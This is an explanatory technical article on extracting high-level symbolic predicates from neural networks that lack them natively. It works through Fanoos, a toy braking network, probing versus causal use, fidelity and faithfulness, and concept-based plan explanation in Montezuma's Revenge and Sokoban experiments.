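# Extracting High-Level Symbolic Predicates from Neural Networks That Do Not Represent Them

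## What does it mean to describe a network with concepts it does not contain?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has adjusted until the program does well on examples. Everything inside it is arithmetic, but engineers, inspectors and users ask questions about it in words, such as "Does it brake hard when the car is moving fast and close to something?" Extracting symbolic predicates means answering such questions with statements that use the same kind of words and are exact enough for a computer to check against the network.

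A network that learned to control brakes received distance and speed as numbers, and nothing in its training required any part of it to stand for "close". Bayani and Mitsch (2020) address this problem in *Fanoos*. Their program, also named Fanoos (Farsi for "lantern"), takes a trained network and a list of defined words, and answers questions about what the network does and when. They describe the task as extracting high-level symbolic knowledge from "systems where such concepts are not natively embedded". A network can lack a concept in more than one sense, however, and a description that uses the concept can still be true.

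### The network as a function

A feed-forward network is a function from an input space (all the lists of numbers it can receive, such as sensor readings) to an output space (all the lists of numbers it can return). The numbers pass through layers of units in one direction, with no loops. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. For a unit with weights w, bias β and activation function ρ, this is

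u(x) = ρ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β).

A common choice for ρ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit's activation is the value it produces on a particular input, and hidden units are the units between the input and the output.

A very small network will serve as the running example. Its inputs are x₁, the distance to an obstacle, and x₂, the speed of a car, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output, the braking force y:

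- h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ + h₂

For instance, at distance 0.2 and speed 0.9, h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0.1 and the braking is 0.8. This controller is not sensible, because replacing x₁ by 1 − x₁ swaps the two hidden units and leaves their sum unchanged. At any given speed, the car therefore brakes as hard at distance 0.9 as at distance 0.1. An engineer would want to know about this flaw, preferably through a description in words.

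### Words as tests

A predicate is a condition that is true or false of given values, and grounding a word means tying it to an exact condition. Here, "close" means x₁ ≤ 0.25, "fast" means x₂ ≥ 0.75, and "brakes hard" means y ≥ 0.5. Somebody chooses these cut-offs, and different ones would change what the words mean. The set of predicates available for describing a network is its vocabulary. Bayani and Mitsch supplied 78 predicates for one of their two test cases, a controller that takes seven numbers as input and balances a jointed pole on a moving cart.

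If the braking network contained the concept "fast", then in the simplest case it would have a hidden unit whose activation passes some threshold exactly when the car is fast. Four inputs are enough to show that it has no such unit for either "fast" or "close".

| Distance x₁ | Speed x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Close? | Fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | no | yes |
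| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | no | no |

The upper two inputs both give h₁ the value 0.2, but they differ in whether "close" applies and in whether "fast" applies. For either word, a test that uses only h₁ gives the same answer for both inputs, so it gets one of them wrong. The lower two inputs show the same for h₂. No function of a single hidden unit, including a threshold, can therefore match either word. h₁ stays constant when distance and speed rise together, so its thresholds are diagonal lines in the input space, while the boundaries of "close" and "fast" are vertical and horizontal.

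The hidden units do have a logical reading, but in different terms. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses a logic in which statements can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. "Not a" has the value 1 − a, "a and b" has the value max(0, a + b − 1), and "a or b" has the value min(1, a + b). If x₁ is the degree to which "the obstacle is far" is true and x₂ is the degree to which "the car is moving quickly" is true, then h₁ is exactly "not far and quick", h₂ is exactly "far and quick", and the output is "h₁ or h₂". In ordinary true-or-false logic, that formula simplifies to "quick". With degrees of truth it does not, because at distance 0.5 and speed 0.5 both conjunctions have the value 0, and the car does not brake at all.

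This network has an exact symbolic description, but the description does not include "close" or "fast" as a driver would mean them. It also depends on the network's whole-number weights. Leandro notes that a unit computing a weighted sum is not in general a Boolean connective, and that it matches graded logic exactly only if its weights are −1, 0 or 1 and its bias is suitable. Ordinary training produces weights like 0.83, so Leandro needs special training methods to push them to whole numbers.

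### True, decodable, used

Someone who says that a network "has to do with" being fast might mean that this predicate is true of the network's behaviour, that an observer can decode it from the activations, or that the network uses it. These claims require different evidence.

A claim about behaviour concerns only the function from inputs to outputs, so "Whenever the car is fast, it brakes hard" can be true without any unit standing for "fast". In the example, the claim holds without exception. At any fixed distance, braking never falls as speed rises, so it is enough to check speed 0.75. At that speed, y is 0.75 − x₁ for distances below 0.25, 0.5 for distances from 0.25 to 0.75, and x₁ − 0.25 for greater distances, so it never drops below 0.5.

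Decodability concerns the activations. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to tell, from the activations alone, whether a concept applies to the current input. In the example, consider only inputs on which both hidden units are above zero. Subtracting one unit from the other gives h₂ − h₁ = 2x₁ − 1, so the car is close exactly when h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.5. A probe that applies this rule makes no errors on those inputs. (Elsewhere it can fail badly. At speed 0.1, distances 0.2 and 0.5 both set the two hidden units to zero, and no probe can tell them apart.)

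Yet on the inputs where that probe is perfect, the network's output does not depend on distance, x₁, because y = h₁ + h₂ = 2x₂ − 1. At speed 0.9, a distance of 0.2 gives hidden activations of 0.7 and 0.1, and a distance of 0.7 gives 0.2 and 0.6. The braking is 0.8 in both cases. Although the probe can decode "close" from the hidden activations, replacing the first pair with the second during the computation would not change the output.

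A native representation here requires both a unit or direction that carries the concept and later computation that uses it. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units, such as h₁ − h₂. Many researchers look for directions that represent concepts because of the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as the view that concepts form linear subspaces of a model's internal representations.

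The gap between decoding and use also appears outside toy examples. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid until it made no mistakes. The network has a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch of the picture. In the final layers, probes could recover the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens from a run on one picture into a run on another (activation patching) did not change the answer. The middle layers showed the reverse. Copying the token of a single shape from a two-shape picture into the same spot in a one-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count only weakly from such tokens. The researchers tested one small model on artificial pictures, and the pattern held across the 20 picture pairs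 they tried.

Language models show a milder version of this. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the relation between a concept and its parent category was linearly decodable in all four models studied. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carried the relation often only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives several reasons why a good probe score can mislead. The probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the concept, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information. A powerful enough probe can even score well by exploiting noise. Intervening on the activations, as Huang and Chang did, provides stronger evidence, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*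 that it too can prove less than it seems to. An intervention can show that a component affects the output without showing what the component does, and when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate.

### Why explaining a planner is a different job

Bayani and Mitsch name one earlier project as the closest in spirit to their own, but stress how it differs. In *Plan Explanation Through Search in an Abstract Model Space*, Sreedharan, Madhusoodanan and colleagues explain the decisions of a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In their example, a rover drives back to its lander to recharge before sampling a rock, and an observer wonders why it didn't go straight to the rock. The planner represents each situation as the set of propositions that are true in it. One possible proposition is that the battery level is above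 75%, which is a precondition for sampling a rock.

The explaining program treats the observer's understanding as the planner's own model with some propositions missing. It searches for the smallest set of propositions that, once restored, makes the observer's alternative plan fail. The search is hard in the worst case (deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete), but the program never has to invent a term or check whether one applies to the planner. Because the battery proposition is already in the planner's model, no separate evidence is needed to show that it is true of the planner's behaviour, that anyone can read it in the planner's state, and that the planner checks it before sampling a rock.

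No part of the braking network represents "close", so the concept can't be recovered from the network. Someone must supply the word and a test for it, and software must then find where in the network's behaviour the test holds. Bayani and Mitsch take on this work, which is why they treat planner explanation as a neighbouring problem rather than a method they could borrow.

### Reading the weights or watching the behaviour

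Researchers have tried to extract rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers, the earliest from 1988. Most surveys sort the methods by how much of the network's internals they use, a scheme that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in 1995.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its input-output pairs. A classic example is TREPAN, the algorithm Craven and Shavlik (1995) described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, which queries the network and builds a decision tree that approximates its outputs. Such methods work on any model, but they give little assurance about what happens inside it. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, asks how anyone can be certain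 that an explanation reflects a model's reasoning when the method ignored the model's structure.

Decompositional methods, in the strict sense that El Mekkaoui and colleagues use, extract a rule for each hidden and output unit and then chain the rules together. They assume that after training each unit takes only a few distinct values, roughly on or off. Forcing h₁ to be either on or off yields the rule "on when speed exceeds distance", which describes the unit fairly well but contains neither of the driver's words. The review also includes an intermediate class, eclectic methods, which examine the units but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

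Two measures of quality correspond to this division. Fidelity is how often a symbolic description gives the same output as the network. It differs from accuracy, which is how often the description gives the correct answer. Faithfulness is whether the description matches the steps the network takes to reach its output.

A rule can match a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. On inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, the rule "the car brakes hard exactly when it is fast" agrees with the example network 93.75% of the time. It fails only in two small triangles, where the car is below speed 0.75 but very near the obstacle or very far from it. That is decent fidelity for such a short rule, but the network never tests speed on its own. Even a description with perfect fidelity can differ from the network's computation. The formula y = max(0, x₂ − x₁, x₁ + x₂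 − 1, 2x₂ − 1) reproduces the network on every input, but the network adds two terms and never compares four. How much that should count against the formula is debatable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness may be unrealistic, and they call for degrees. Odense notes that a symbolic system can usually match a network as closely as one likes, but may then be no easier to read than the network.

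Bayani and Mitsch class Fanoos as decompositional, on the looser definition that it uses the network's internals. Fanoos pushes whole ranges of inputs through the weights to bound the outputs, which lets it make guarantees that no finite sample of input-output pairs could support. But it attaches no predicate to any hidden unit, and its answers relate inputs to outputs, so it looks eclectic under the finer scheme of El Mekkaoui and colleagues. The label matters because Bayani and Mitsch also write that their descriptions are "necessarily reflective of the mechanism under study". That is a reasonable claim about how the formally guaranteed answers reflect the input-output function, but the method cannot support it as a claim about which concepts the network uses to produce its output.

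## How is a predicate defined over inputs, over outputs, or over both?

The predicate "close" depends only on an input, the distance reading, and "brakes hard" depends only on an output, the braking force. "The car brakes no harder than its speed" depends on both, since it compares the braking force with the speed. These differences determine which questions a user can ask Fanoos and which words can appear in the reply.

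### Sorting predicates by their variables

Bayani and Mitsch define predicates through the names of the network's variables. Write S_I for the input space and S_O for the output space, and V(S_I) and V(S_O) for their variables. In the braking network, V(S_I) = {x₁, x₂} and V(S_O) = {y}. The joint space S_IO has all three variables, so each of its points consists of an input and an output. A free variable of a predicate p is one that needs a value before p becomes true or false, and FV(p) is the set of p's free variables. Every predicate in the vocabulary must satisfy FV(p) ⊆ V(S_IO), which leaves three possibilities:

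- An input predicate has only input variables. "Close", x₁ ≤ 0.25, has FV = {x₁}.
- An output predicate has only output variables. "Brakes hard", y ≥ 0.5, has FV = {y}.
- A joint predicate has at least one variable of each sort. "Brakes no harder than its speed", y ≤ x₂, has FV = {x₂, y}.

The hidden activations h₁ and h₂ are not on the list of variables, so no predicate of any kind can mention them.

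The word "free" matters when a condition contains "some" or "every". The condition "some number y satisfies both y ≥ 0.5 and y ≤ x₂" contains y, but nobody has to supply a value for it. Only x₂ is free, and the condition is equivalent to x₂ ≥ 0.5, which is an input predicate. The definition also covers compound statements such as "If the car is fast, it brakes hard". This statement has the free variables x₂ and y, so it is a condition on the joint space, although it combines one input predicate with one output predicate.

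### A joint predicate that holds everywhere

Many points in the joint space violate y ≤ x₂, for instance speed 0.3 with braking 0.8, but the braking network never produces any of them. Checking the four combinations of hidden units that can be above zero is enough to prove this.

| Units above zero | Braking y | Why y ≤ x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | speed is at least 0 |
| h₁ only | x₂ − x₁ | distance is at least 0 |
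| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | distance is at most 1 |
| both | 2x₂ − 1 | speed is at most 1, so 2x₂ − 1 ≤ x₂ |

Every row relies on one of the limits of the input space. Without those limits, the claim that y ≤ x₂ is false. For example, at distance 1.5 and speed 0.5, h₂ is 1 and the car brakes with force 1, twice its speed. Bayani and Mitsch likewise assume a bounded input space, and anything Fanoos finds holds only within those bounds. Within the limits of our example, y ≤ x₂ is the tightest upper bound on braking that depends only on speed, because braking equals speed at distances 0 and 1 at every speed.

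### Why separate conditions cannot replace it

The predicate y ≤ x₂ cannot be written as an input condition A joined by "and" to an output condition B. Speed 0.3 with braking 0.2 satisfies the predicate, so A must hold for speed 0.3 at any distance. Speed 0.9 with braking 0.8 also satisfies it, so B must hold for braking 0.8. "A and B" would therefore hold for speed 0.3 with braking 0.8, which violates y ≤ x₂.

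Longer combinations also fail to express y ≤ x₂. Each braking value makes some conditions in a finite list of m output conditions true and the rest false, which gives at most 2^m patterns. Since there are infinitely many braking values, two of them, a and b with a < b, must share a pattern. No combination of these output conditions with input conditions, using "and", "or" and "not", can then distinguish braking a from braking b on the same input. But when the speed x₂ is a, y ≤ x₂ is true for braking a and false for braking b.

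A list of separate conditions can approximate the rule that braking never exceeds speed. One such list has nine conditions, running in steps of 0.1 from "if speed is below 0.1, braking is at most 0.1" to "if speed is below 0.9, braking is at most 0.9". Because braking never exceeds 1, these conditions guarantee that braking exceeds speed by at most 0.1. Adding more conditions would reduce that margin, but not to zero.

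One objection is that once the network is fixed, its output depends only on its input, so any joint predicate picks out the set of inputs on which the network makes it true. For y ≤ x₂ that set is the whole input space, and the trivial condition "distance is between 0 and 1" picks out the same set. The two conditions are equivalent for this network, but they differ in meaning. A controller that always brakes with full force would satisfy the trivial condition but violate y ≤ x₂ at every speed below 1. An engineer who learns that y ≤ x₂ holds has ruled out that controller and many others.

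### The questions Fanoos accepts

A question to Fanoos has a type, such as "when do you", and content made up of predicates joined by "and" and "or". In Bayani and Mitsch's terms, a question *accepts* the values that fit its content and *illuminates* the variables that the reply describes.

| Question type | Variables allowed in the content | What the reply describes |
|---|---|---|
| When do you … | outputs only | inputs |
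| What do you do when … | inputs only | outputs |
| What are the circumstances in which … | inputs and outputs | inputs and outputs together |

The question "When do you brake hard?" specifies a set of outputs, and the answer describes the inputs that lead to them. The predicate in the question must therefore be true or false of an output alone. "When do you brake no harder than your speed?" doesn't meet this requirement, because whether a braking force of 0.4 satisfies the predicate depends on the speed, which is an input. Questions of the form "What do you do when...?" specify a set of inputs instead, so their predicates must be true or false of an input alone.

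Bayani and Mitsch swapped these two restrictions by mistake in earlier versions of their paper and corrected them with an erratum in the February 2022 version. The swapped restrictions would have ruled out one of their own sample questions, "When do you move at high speed?", because they banned output variables and the speed is an output of the system.

Someone who wants to know when the car brakes hard while close to an obstacle must use the remaining type of question, "What are the circumstances in which the car is close and brakes hard?" This doesn't need a joint predicate because the question can combine an input predicate with an output predicate. Bayani and Mitsch give a similar example, in which the user asks about circumstances where a vehicle is close to its target position and steers to the right, or else moves at low speed. This type of question need not mention both inputs and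 outputs. A user can also ask "What are the circumstances in which the car is close?", but the reply can contain different information from the reply to "What do you do when close?"

That difference is large on the braking network. Among inputs with a distance x₁ of at most 0.25, the braking force takes every value from 0 (when the car stands still) to 1 (at full speed), so a reply about outputs alone is uninformative. However, the force always lies between x₂ − x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is the speed, so for these inputs it stays within 0.25 of the speed. A reply that describes inputs and outputs together can include this bound if the vocabulary contains a joint predicate for it.

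Bayani and Mitsch describe the replies as conservative, meaning that they may include extra situations but never leave out one that belongs. The question's content therefore implies the reply, but the reverse need not hold. "What do you do when fast?" can get the reply "brake hard", which means that a fast car always brakes hard. "When do you brake hard?" can get the reply "when speed is at least 0.5". This is correct because y ≥ 0.5 and y ≤ x₂ together give x₂ ≥ 0.5, but it doesn't mean that the car brakes hard at all such speeds. At distance 0.5 and speed 0.6, for example, the braking force is only 0.2. The reply "when fast" would be wrong, even though fast cars always brake hard, because it leaves out inputs such as distance 0.1 and speed 0.7, where the force is 0.6.

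### What "usually" changes

Each question type has a variant with "usually", as in "When do you usually move at low speed or steer to the left?" The restrictions on variables stay the same, but the test changes. For an ordinary question, Fanoos passes the predicates to a solver, a program that determines whether any values in a given region satisfy a formula. Each predicate must therefore be written as an explicit formula. For a "usually" question, Fanoos draws random points from the region and checks whether the content is true of any of them. This requires only a way to evaluate a predicate on given values, so a predicate could be code that no solver can analyse.

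Bayani and Mitsch introduced the "usually" variant to avoid cases that are possible in theory but practically never occur. For example, the braking network brakes with force 1 only when the speed is exactly 1, and those inputs form one edge of the input square. The answer to "When do you brake with full force?" has to include that edge. The "usually" version will almost certainly find nothing, because the edge has no area and a random point practically never lands on it. An engineer checking a safety limit would want the first answer, while someone who wants a general impression might prefer the second.

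In ordinary English, "usually" means "more often than not", but Fanoos keeps a region if the content is true of a single sampled point. With enough samples, a region where the car brakes hard one time in fifty could pass. The user gets a description of where something happens often enough for sampling to find it, without the guarantee that the description is complete.

### The two systems and their vocabularies

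Bayani and Mitsch tried Fanoos on two trained systems. One is a neural network that balances a two-segment pole on a cart (an inverted double pendulum). Only the cart has a motor, and the segments swing freely in the same plane. The network came from earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its seven inputs are the angles of the two segments, the cart's position, the rates of change of these three quantities, and a coordinate of the upper segment's end. (The main text calls this last input a y-coordinate, but a footnote describes a horizontal offset, and the matching predicates have names like "endOfPole2_x Near Normal Levels".) The network's outputs are a torque between −1 and 1 newton-metres and a state-value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation.

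Bayani and Mitsch based the limits of the pendulum's input space on the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles in simulated runs, widened to include rarer situations. Training runs ended whenever the upper segment dropped below a certain height, so some questions concern states that may never have occurred in training. Such questions can help someone find out whether the controller would even attempt a recovery.

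The other system, which predicts a computer's activity, is a polynomial regression rather than a neural network. It multiplies powers and products of its inputs by fitted coefficients and adds them up. The five inputs measure reads from memory, system calls, read calls, free memory and free swap space (disk space used as memory). The three outputs are writes to memory, write calls and the share of time the processor spends on users' programs. Each output is a sum of 56 terms, covering every term up to the third degree. Bayani and Mitsch report over 90% accuracy on the tenth of the data they held back for testing, better than similar models of degree 1, 2 or 4. The predicates are sorted in the same way as for the first system, since the sorting depends only on the names of the inputs and outputs.

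| | Pendulum controller | CPU-usage model |
|---|---|---|
| Input variables | 7 | 5 |
| Output variables | 2 | 3 |
| Input predicates | 62 | 33 |
| Output predicates | 12 | 19 |
| Joint predicates | 4 | 8 |
| All predicates | 78 | 60 |

### Why joint predicates are few

Joint predicates make up about 5% of the pendulum's vocabulary and 13% of the CPU model's. The pendulum's seven inputs and two outputs can be paired in 14 ways, and the CPU model's five inputs and three outputs in 15, but each vocabulary has fewer joint predicates than pairs. Bayani and Mitsch do not explain the small numbers, but several causes are likely.

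The simplest explanation for why joint predicates are less common is how people write vocabularies. A rule such as "call the top tenth of a variable's values high" yields single-variable predicates for every variable without further thought. For a joint predicate, someone has to think of a relation worth naming, and the quantities usually have to be comparable. A torque and an angle have different units, so "the torque is less than the angle" means little to an engineer. Read calls and write calls are both counts, so "more writes than reads" makes sense if both are on the same scale. That may be why the CPU model has twice as many joint predicates from a smaller vocabulary, though this is a guess.

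Joint predicates also have fewer uses in Fanoos. They can't appear in "when do you" or "what do you do when" questions, or in the replies, because those replies describe only inputs or only outputs. They can appear only in "what are the circumstances in which" questions and their "usually" variant. Joint predicates are harder to confirm, too, since a pair of ranges for speed and braking includes combinations that the network never produces.

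Even where joint predicates are allowed, it is often enough to combine predicates about inputs alone with predicates about outputs alone. In a session that Bayani and Mitsch print, the user asks when the lower pole rotates slowly and the torque is large. One line of the reply combines "pole2angle_to_right", which is about an input, with "statevalueestimate_very_low", which is about an output. Some relations that seem to need a joint predicate can also be expressed this way. For example, "the motor pushes toward the side to which the pole leans" means the same as "the pole leans left and the motor pushes left, or the pole leans right and the motor pushes right". A joint predicate would make this relation shorter to state but would not let the vocabulary express anything new.

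Relations of degree, such as "brakes no harder than its speed", "stays within 0.25 of the speed" and "predicts more writes than reads", relate an output to an input across a continuous range. No finite combination of separate conditions on inputs and outputs is equivalent to them. Approximating them takes many cut-offs, and these vocabularies are coarse. The pendulum's has about nine predicates per input and six per output. With six evenly spaced cut-offs each for speed and braking, it would take six rules to establish that braking is no harder than speed (y ≤ x₂), and only to within one seventh of the full scale.

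## Where do the predicates come from?

An engineer can choose the cut-offs in a vocabulary, for example by defining "fast" as x₂ ≥ 0.75, or a program can compute them from data such as recorded speeds. Neither approach works well when the inputs are images or text, because nobody knows how to write "a pedestrian is ahead" as a formula over pixels. For such inputs, researchers train a classifier on examples or use a large pretrained model to determine whether a word applies.

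| Source of the predicate | Main cost | Precision of the test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written or generated formula | An expert's time | Exact | The cut-off differs from what readers mean by the word |
| Classifier trained on examples | Labelled examples for every concept | Approximate, with a measurable error rate | Missed cases, and concepts that nobody listed |
| Invention for a planner | Demonstrations and a long search | Exact for formulas, approximate for images | The predicate helps the planner but has no obvious name |
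| Sentence judged by a language model | Many calls to the model | Varies with the model and the wording | The model applies the sentence differently from a reader |

### Formulas and quantiles

Bayani and Mitsch suggest generating most predicates with a program and adding a few by hand for special cases. The program needs a rule for words like "high", and they propose using quantiles. For example, a value could count as "high" if it reaches the 90th percentile of some sample data.

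Quantiles work on skewed data and don't require an engineer to know what a normal reading is for each sensor. In the CPU-usage model, 0 stands for the lowest reading in the training data and 1 for the highest, yet 95% of the values for memory reads are at most 0.037. If "high" meant the top tenth of the scale, it would almost never apply. If it means above the 90th percentile, which is at most 0.037, it applies to a tenth of the data. But then a memory read rate at 4% of the highest rate in the training data counts as "high", which might surprise an administrator.

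The meaning of "fast" also changes with the sample. Suppose the recorded speeds of the car with the braking network are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then "fast" begins at the 90th percentile, 0.9, and "Whenever the car is fast, it brakes hard" is true. If the recordings come from a car park, with speeds spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, "fast" begins at 0.45. At that speed and distance 0.5, the car doesn't brake at all, so the same sentence about the same network is false. A reader needs the threshold to know what the sentence means, and Bayani and Mitsch suggest an interface could display it when the user clicks on or hovers over a word.

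Quantile words are also less selective in combination than they look. If seven inputs vary independently and each is "high" in 10% of situations, at least one of them is "high" in 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, of situations.

### Is supplying the words a separate problem?

Bayani and Mitsch regard predicate generation as important but distinct from the problem Fanoos addresses, and they deny that requiring predicates merely moves the difficulty elsewhere. They compare Fanoos to a database, which people consider a sensible solution even though the component that optimises queries can often be improved. They contrast this with reducing the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) to the knapsack problem, which nobody would call a solution, since the knapsack problem is also hard.

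The analogy holds when a word is missing, but not when a word is badly grounded. A database with a poor query optimiser still returns the right answer, only more slowly. Similarly, when no named predicate fits a region, Fanoos still returns a true answer, a box-range predicate that lists numerical ranges. But if "fast" is defined as a speed of at least 0.45, Fanoos may prove something about speeds of at least 0.45 that the user will take as a statement about fast cars, and no improvement to the rest of the program can correct that misreading.

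How much of the difficulty moves to defining the words also depends on the inputs. The pendulum controller receives seven named quantities, so defining words for them is fairly easy and finding where the words hold is harder. For a network that receives camera images, defining the words may be as hard as the network's own task. Bayani and Mitsch accept that predicates for such inputs may be reliable but imperfect. They mention using an ordinary vision system to pick out objects and asking Fanoos about usual rather than worst-case behaviour. Their claim that the problems are separable is therefore convincing for simple sensor readings, but with images the user loses a main attraction of the method, the formal guarantee about the word.

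Bayani and Mitsch also tried to learn predicates through inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The rules are readable, but getting Metagol, one such program, to handle numbers took considerable effort. A concept learned from examples can also be too narrow. A program that has seen only sharp left turns might make "left" part of its definition of a sharp turn, so they want users to be able to declare that mirroring a turn makes no difference.

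### Training a classifier for each concept

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, let users supply the concepts. Their program explains why an agent follows its own plan rather than an alternative the user has suggested. Sreedharan's earlier work on planners could use propositions from the planner's own model, but here that model may be a simulator or a neural network that the user can't read. Each of the user's concepts therefore gets a classifier, trained on positive and negative examples, that outputs whether the concept is present in a given state. (The classifier can take either the state itself or a network's hidden activations as input.)

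In one of their examples, from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumps over a skull and the user wonders why it doesn't just walk left. Walking left fails, and a good explanation names a precondition, a concept that must be present for the action to work but is absent here. The program finds one as follows:

1. It lists all the concepts that are absent from the state where the action failed.
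2. It takes a random walk from a state on the plan or on the user's alternative, which leads to a nearby state.
3. It tries the action there in the simulator. If the action works, the program crosses off every listed concept that is absent from this state, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used up its sampling budget, then reports a concept that is still on the list.

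Suppose the list contains "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". The agent can walk left across an open platform with no ladder, key or skull nearby, which rules out "on a ladder" and "holding the key". The program then reports that walking left failed because there was a skull on the left.

A true precondition is present wherever the action works, so step 3 can never cross it off. If the list becomes empty, then no single concept in the vocabulary explains the failure, and the vocabulary is incomplete.

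We can apply the same search to the braking network, replacing "the action works" with "the car brakes hard". Suppose an engineer whose only concepts are "close" and "fast" asks why the car doesn't brake hard at distance 0.5 and speed 0.6. Both concepts are absent there, so both go on the list.

| Distance | Speed | Braking | Close? | Fast? | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 (not hard) | no | no | close, fast |
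| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 (hard) | no | yes | fast |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 (hard) | yes | no | none |

Two samples rule out every concept on the list. Sreedharan and Soni's group note that a program can build compound concepts from the existing ones without more help from the user. "Close or fast" fits both samples, but an input with distance 0.9 and speed 0.7 rules it out, because the car brakes there with force 0.6. The missing concept is "far", meaning a distance of at least 0.75. "Close, far or fast" is true of every input on which the car brakes hard and false of the input the engineer asked about. The search for the missing concept has exposed the controller's main flaw, which is that it brakes as hard for distant obstacles as for near ones.

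Finding a concept still on the list proves less. If sampling had stopped after one input, the program would have reported that the car failed to brake hard because it wasn't fast, but further sampling shows that this explanation is wrong.

### What classifier errors do to the search

With a trained classifier, an empty list can be a false alarm. If the classifier misses the true precondition in a single state where the action works, the program removes it from the list. Suppose a classifier randomly misses its concept once in every 400 times on average. Over 400 successful samples, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − (399/400)⁴⁰⁰, or about 63%. Sreedharan and colleagues found that some of their less accurate classifiers emptied the list this way.

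They therefore replaced crossing-off with probabilities. Each concept starts with a prior probability of being a precondition, and each successful sample raises or lowers it. The program drops the concept only if the probability falls below 0.01. If the classifier makes no mistakes and the concept is present in a fraction p of all states, finding it in a state where the action works multiplies the odds that it is a precondition by 1/p. The odds rise tenfold for a concept present in a tenth of states, but only by about 1% for one present in 99% of them.

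This formula assumes that an irrelevant concept is as common in states where the action works as in other states. The researchers checked this in one of their games, a version of the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, and the two frequencies differed by less than 0.02 for every irrelevant concept.

### The game experiments

For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers chose ten concepts for each of two screens and added their negations. The classifiers were 99.72% accurate on average. The search found the correct precondition for each of four failing actions within 500 samples. Its confidence was only about 0.5 for the three failures on the first screen and 0.86 for the one on the other screen. The low figures make sense because concepts such as "not on a rope" are true in most states, so each sample adds little confidence that they are preconditions.

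The *Sokoban* experiments used concepts from people outside the research team. In one version of the game, each push of the box carries ten times the usual penalty unless the player has first turned on a switch. In another, the penalty is ten times as high for pushing from certain pink cells. Thirteen graduate students tried the games and described the concepts they thought mattered, which gave 25 distinct concepts for the switch version and 38 for the pink-cell version. The researchers used 18 and 32 of these, plus negations. They discarded a few because they couldn't work out what the student meant.

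To explain higher costs, the program looks for statements of the form "pushing the box costs at least 10 when the player is on a pink cell". It sets the minimum in each statement to the lowest cost it has observed for that action in states where the concept holds. It starts with single concepts and moves on to larger sets until the statements show that the user's alternative costs more than the agent's plan. If the whole vocabulary isn't enough, it reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. In both versions it found the intended concept with a confidence above 0.99.

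These results give little indication of how much work a real user would have to do to supply a vocabulary, because scripts produced the labels. Most of the *Montezuma* concepts had about 600 positive and 1,200 negative examples, and labelling by hand would have required roughly 18,000 judgements per screen. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting all the concepts from one person may be taxing and suggest shared databases of common concepts for each field. The search also sampled the games' simulators rather than a trained network, so the preconditions it found are rules of the games.

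The team also tested whether people find such explanations useful. Twenty graduate students compared an explanation that named the missing concept with a plain statement that the action fails in that state, and 19 preferred the one with the concept. For explanations about costs, the paper's main text reports that 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based version, but its appendix gives 14. The discrepancy matters because, if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12%.

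In another study, students played the version of *Sokoban* that requires the switch. Whenever they tried an impossible action, one group saw the missing concept and the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen that most influence a trained agent. The 23 students who saw concepts finished in 44 seconds on average, while the 25 who saw maps took 134 seconds. The maps always highlighted the switch but didn't show what to do with it, whereas telling students that the switch isn't on almost tells them the solution. The study is good evidence that words can convey a rule faster than highlighting can, but it didn't test whether the words describe a network correctly.

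### Predicates that make planning faster

In robotics, a program can invent the predicates itself. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for planners that first search for a plan in symbols ("pick up block 2, put it on block 3") and then for the exact grips and positions to carry it out. The program starts with only the predicates that describe goals, such as one block being on another, and 50 to 200 demonstrations of solved tasks.

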